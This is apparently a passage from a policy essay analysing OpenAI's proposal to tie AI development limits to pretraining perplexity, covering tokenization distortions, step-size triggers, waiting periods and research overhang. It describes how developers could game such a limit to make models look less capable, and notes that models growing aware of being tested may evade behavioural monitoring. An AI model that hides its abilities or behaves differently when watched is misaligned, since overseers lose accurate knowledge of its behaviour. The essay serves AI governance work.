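Mint's *Explained* sets out four limitations of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, progress will look slower, while each small improvement in the score will bring a larger increase in ability.

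For a trigger, perplexity's most damaging omission is the effect of later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although almost three years separate them. A trigger on perplexity would not have fired in that time, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously, mostly through later training and the move to reasoning.

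Changes in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also distort the curve. If a passage has a total loss of 100, its average loss per token is 1.0 when it is split into 100 tokens and 1.11 when it is split into 90. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would avoid this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

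Before Pachocki made his proposal, Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, had warned against trusting perplexity blindly when choosing between models. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. That is a serious obstacle to a shared limit, but not to a company's own trigger, which needs only scores measured the same way across its own models.

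A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Because perplexity is calculated from the logarithm of each token's probability, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but detecting subtler ones, such as training on data that worsens the score, would require inspecting the training methods and perhaps training the model a little further to reveal its abilities.

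Larsen and colleagues also think that further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a perplexity limit would not prevent the outcome that OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. They still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed shared standard would slow development and developers could improve it later. Their argument is persuasive as long as nobody treats a score above the limit as evidence that a model is safe.

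### Setting a limit without knowing the next ability

A designer can use the old scores to help estimate how fast models are approaching a given value, but not to determine which value is dangerous. Pachocki concedes that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted at which score each ability would appear.

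The list of scores and abilities was also compiled in hindsight, like a study of early warnings that includes only systems that collapsed. It contains the scores at which OpenAI noticed something new, but omits the scores at which nothing happened and the abilities that arrived without any change in score. A developer who read it as a scale of danger would be calibrating on a few cases chosen because they fit the pattern.

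Developers could instead limit the size of each step. They might agree to stop and test after every fall of 0.02 in log-perplexity. At the speed of 2026, that would mean stopping about every seven weeks, compared with every 11 months at the earlier speed. They would need to judge how big a jump in ability they could cope with, but would not have to predict where the next one will occur. The steps would have to get smaller near the floor, and a separate trigger would have to cover later training.

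A stop also needs a rule for ending it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify what milestone would allow developers to go beyond a limit, how they would measure it or who would verify it. His only example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not set a first limit either.

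On 30 November OpenAI went slightly further. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Perplexity would be used alongside other evaluations, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. That is a sensible place to start, since Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. But to work as a release rule, this threshold also needs a number, such as the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that the monitors must catch.

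### Waiting periods

A developer can also slow down without measuring the pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. One way to do this is to wait a fixed period between finishing a model and using it.

In OpenAI's example of a fivefold pace, a new generation takes four weeks instead of the 20 it took in 2024. A compulsory wait of 13 weeks after each generation would stretch the cycle to 17 weeks, close to the 2024 pace. The same wait in 2024 would have stretched the cycle from 20 weeks to 33. A fixed wait therefore slows fast development by a far larger proportion than slow development, and it doesn't require agreement on whether the acceleration is 1.4-fold or 1.9-fold.

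This works only if the company keeps the new model out of its own research during the wait. If the wait applies only to public release, researchers can start using the model to develop its successor the same day. Even under a strict wait, they can use older models to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, and warn that a company could catch up very quickly once a limit was relaxed or broken, or that somebody could steal the methods. If research continued at five times the 2024 pace throughout a 17-week cycle, the next model would contain 85 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, more than four generations in one step. Larsen and colleagues therefore want developers to limit progress in training methods as well as training runs.
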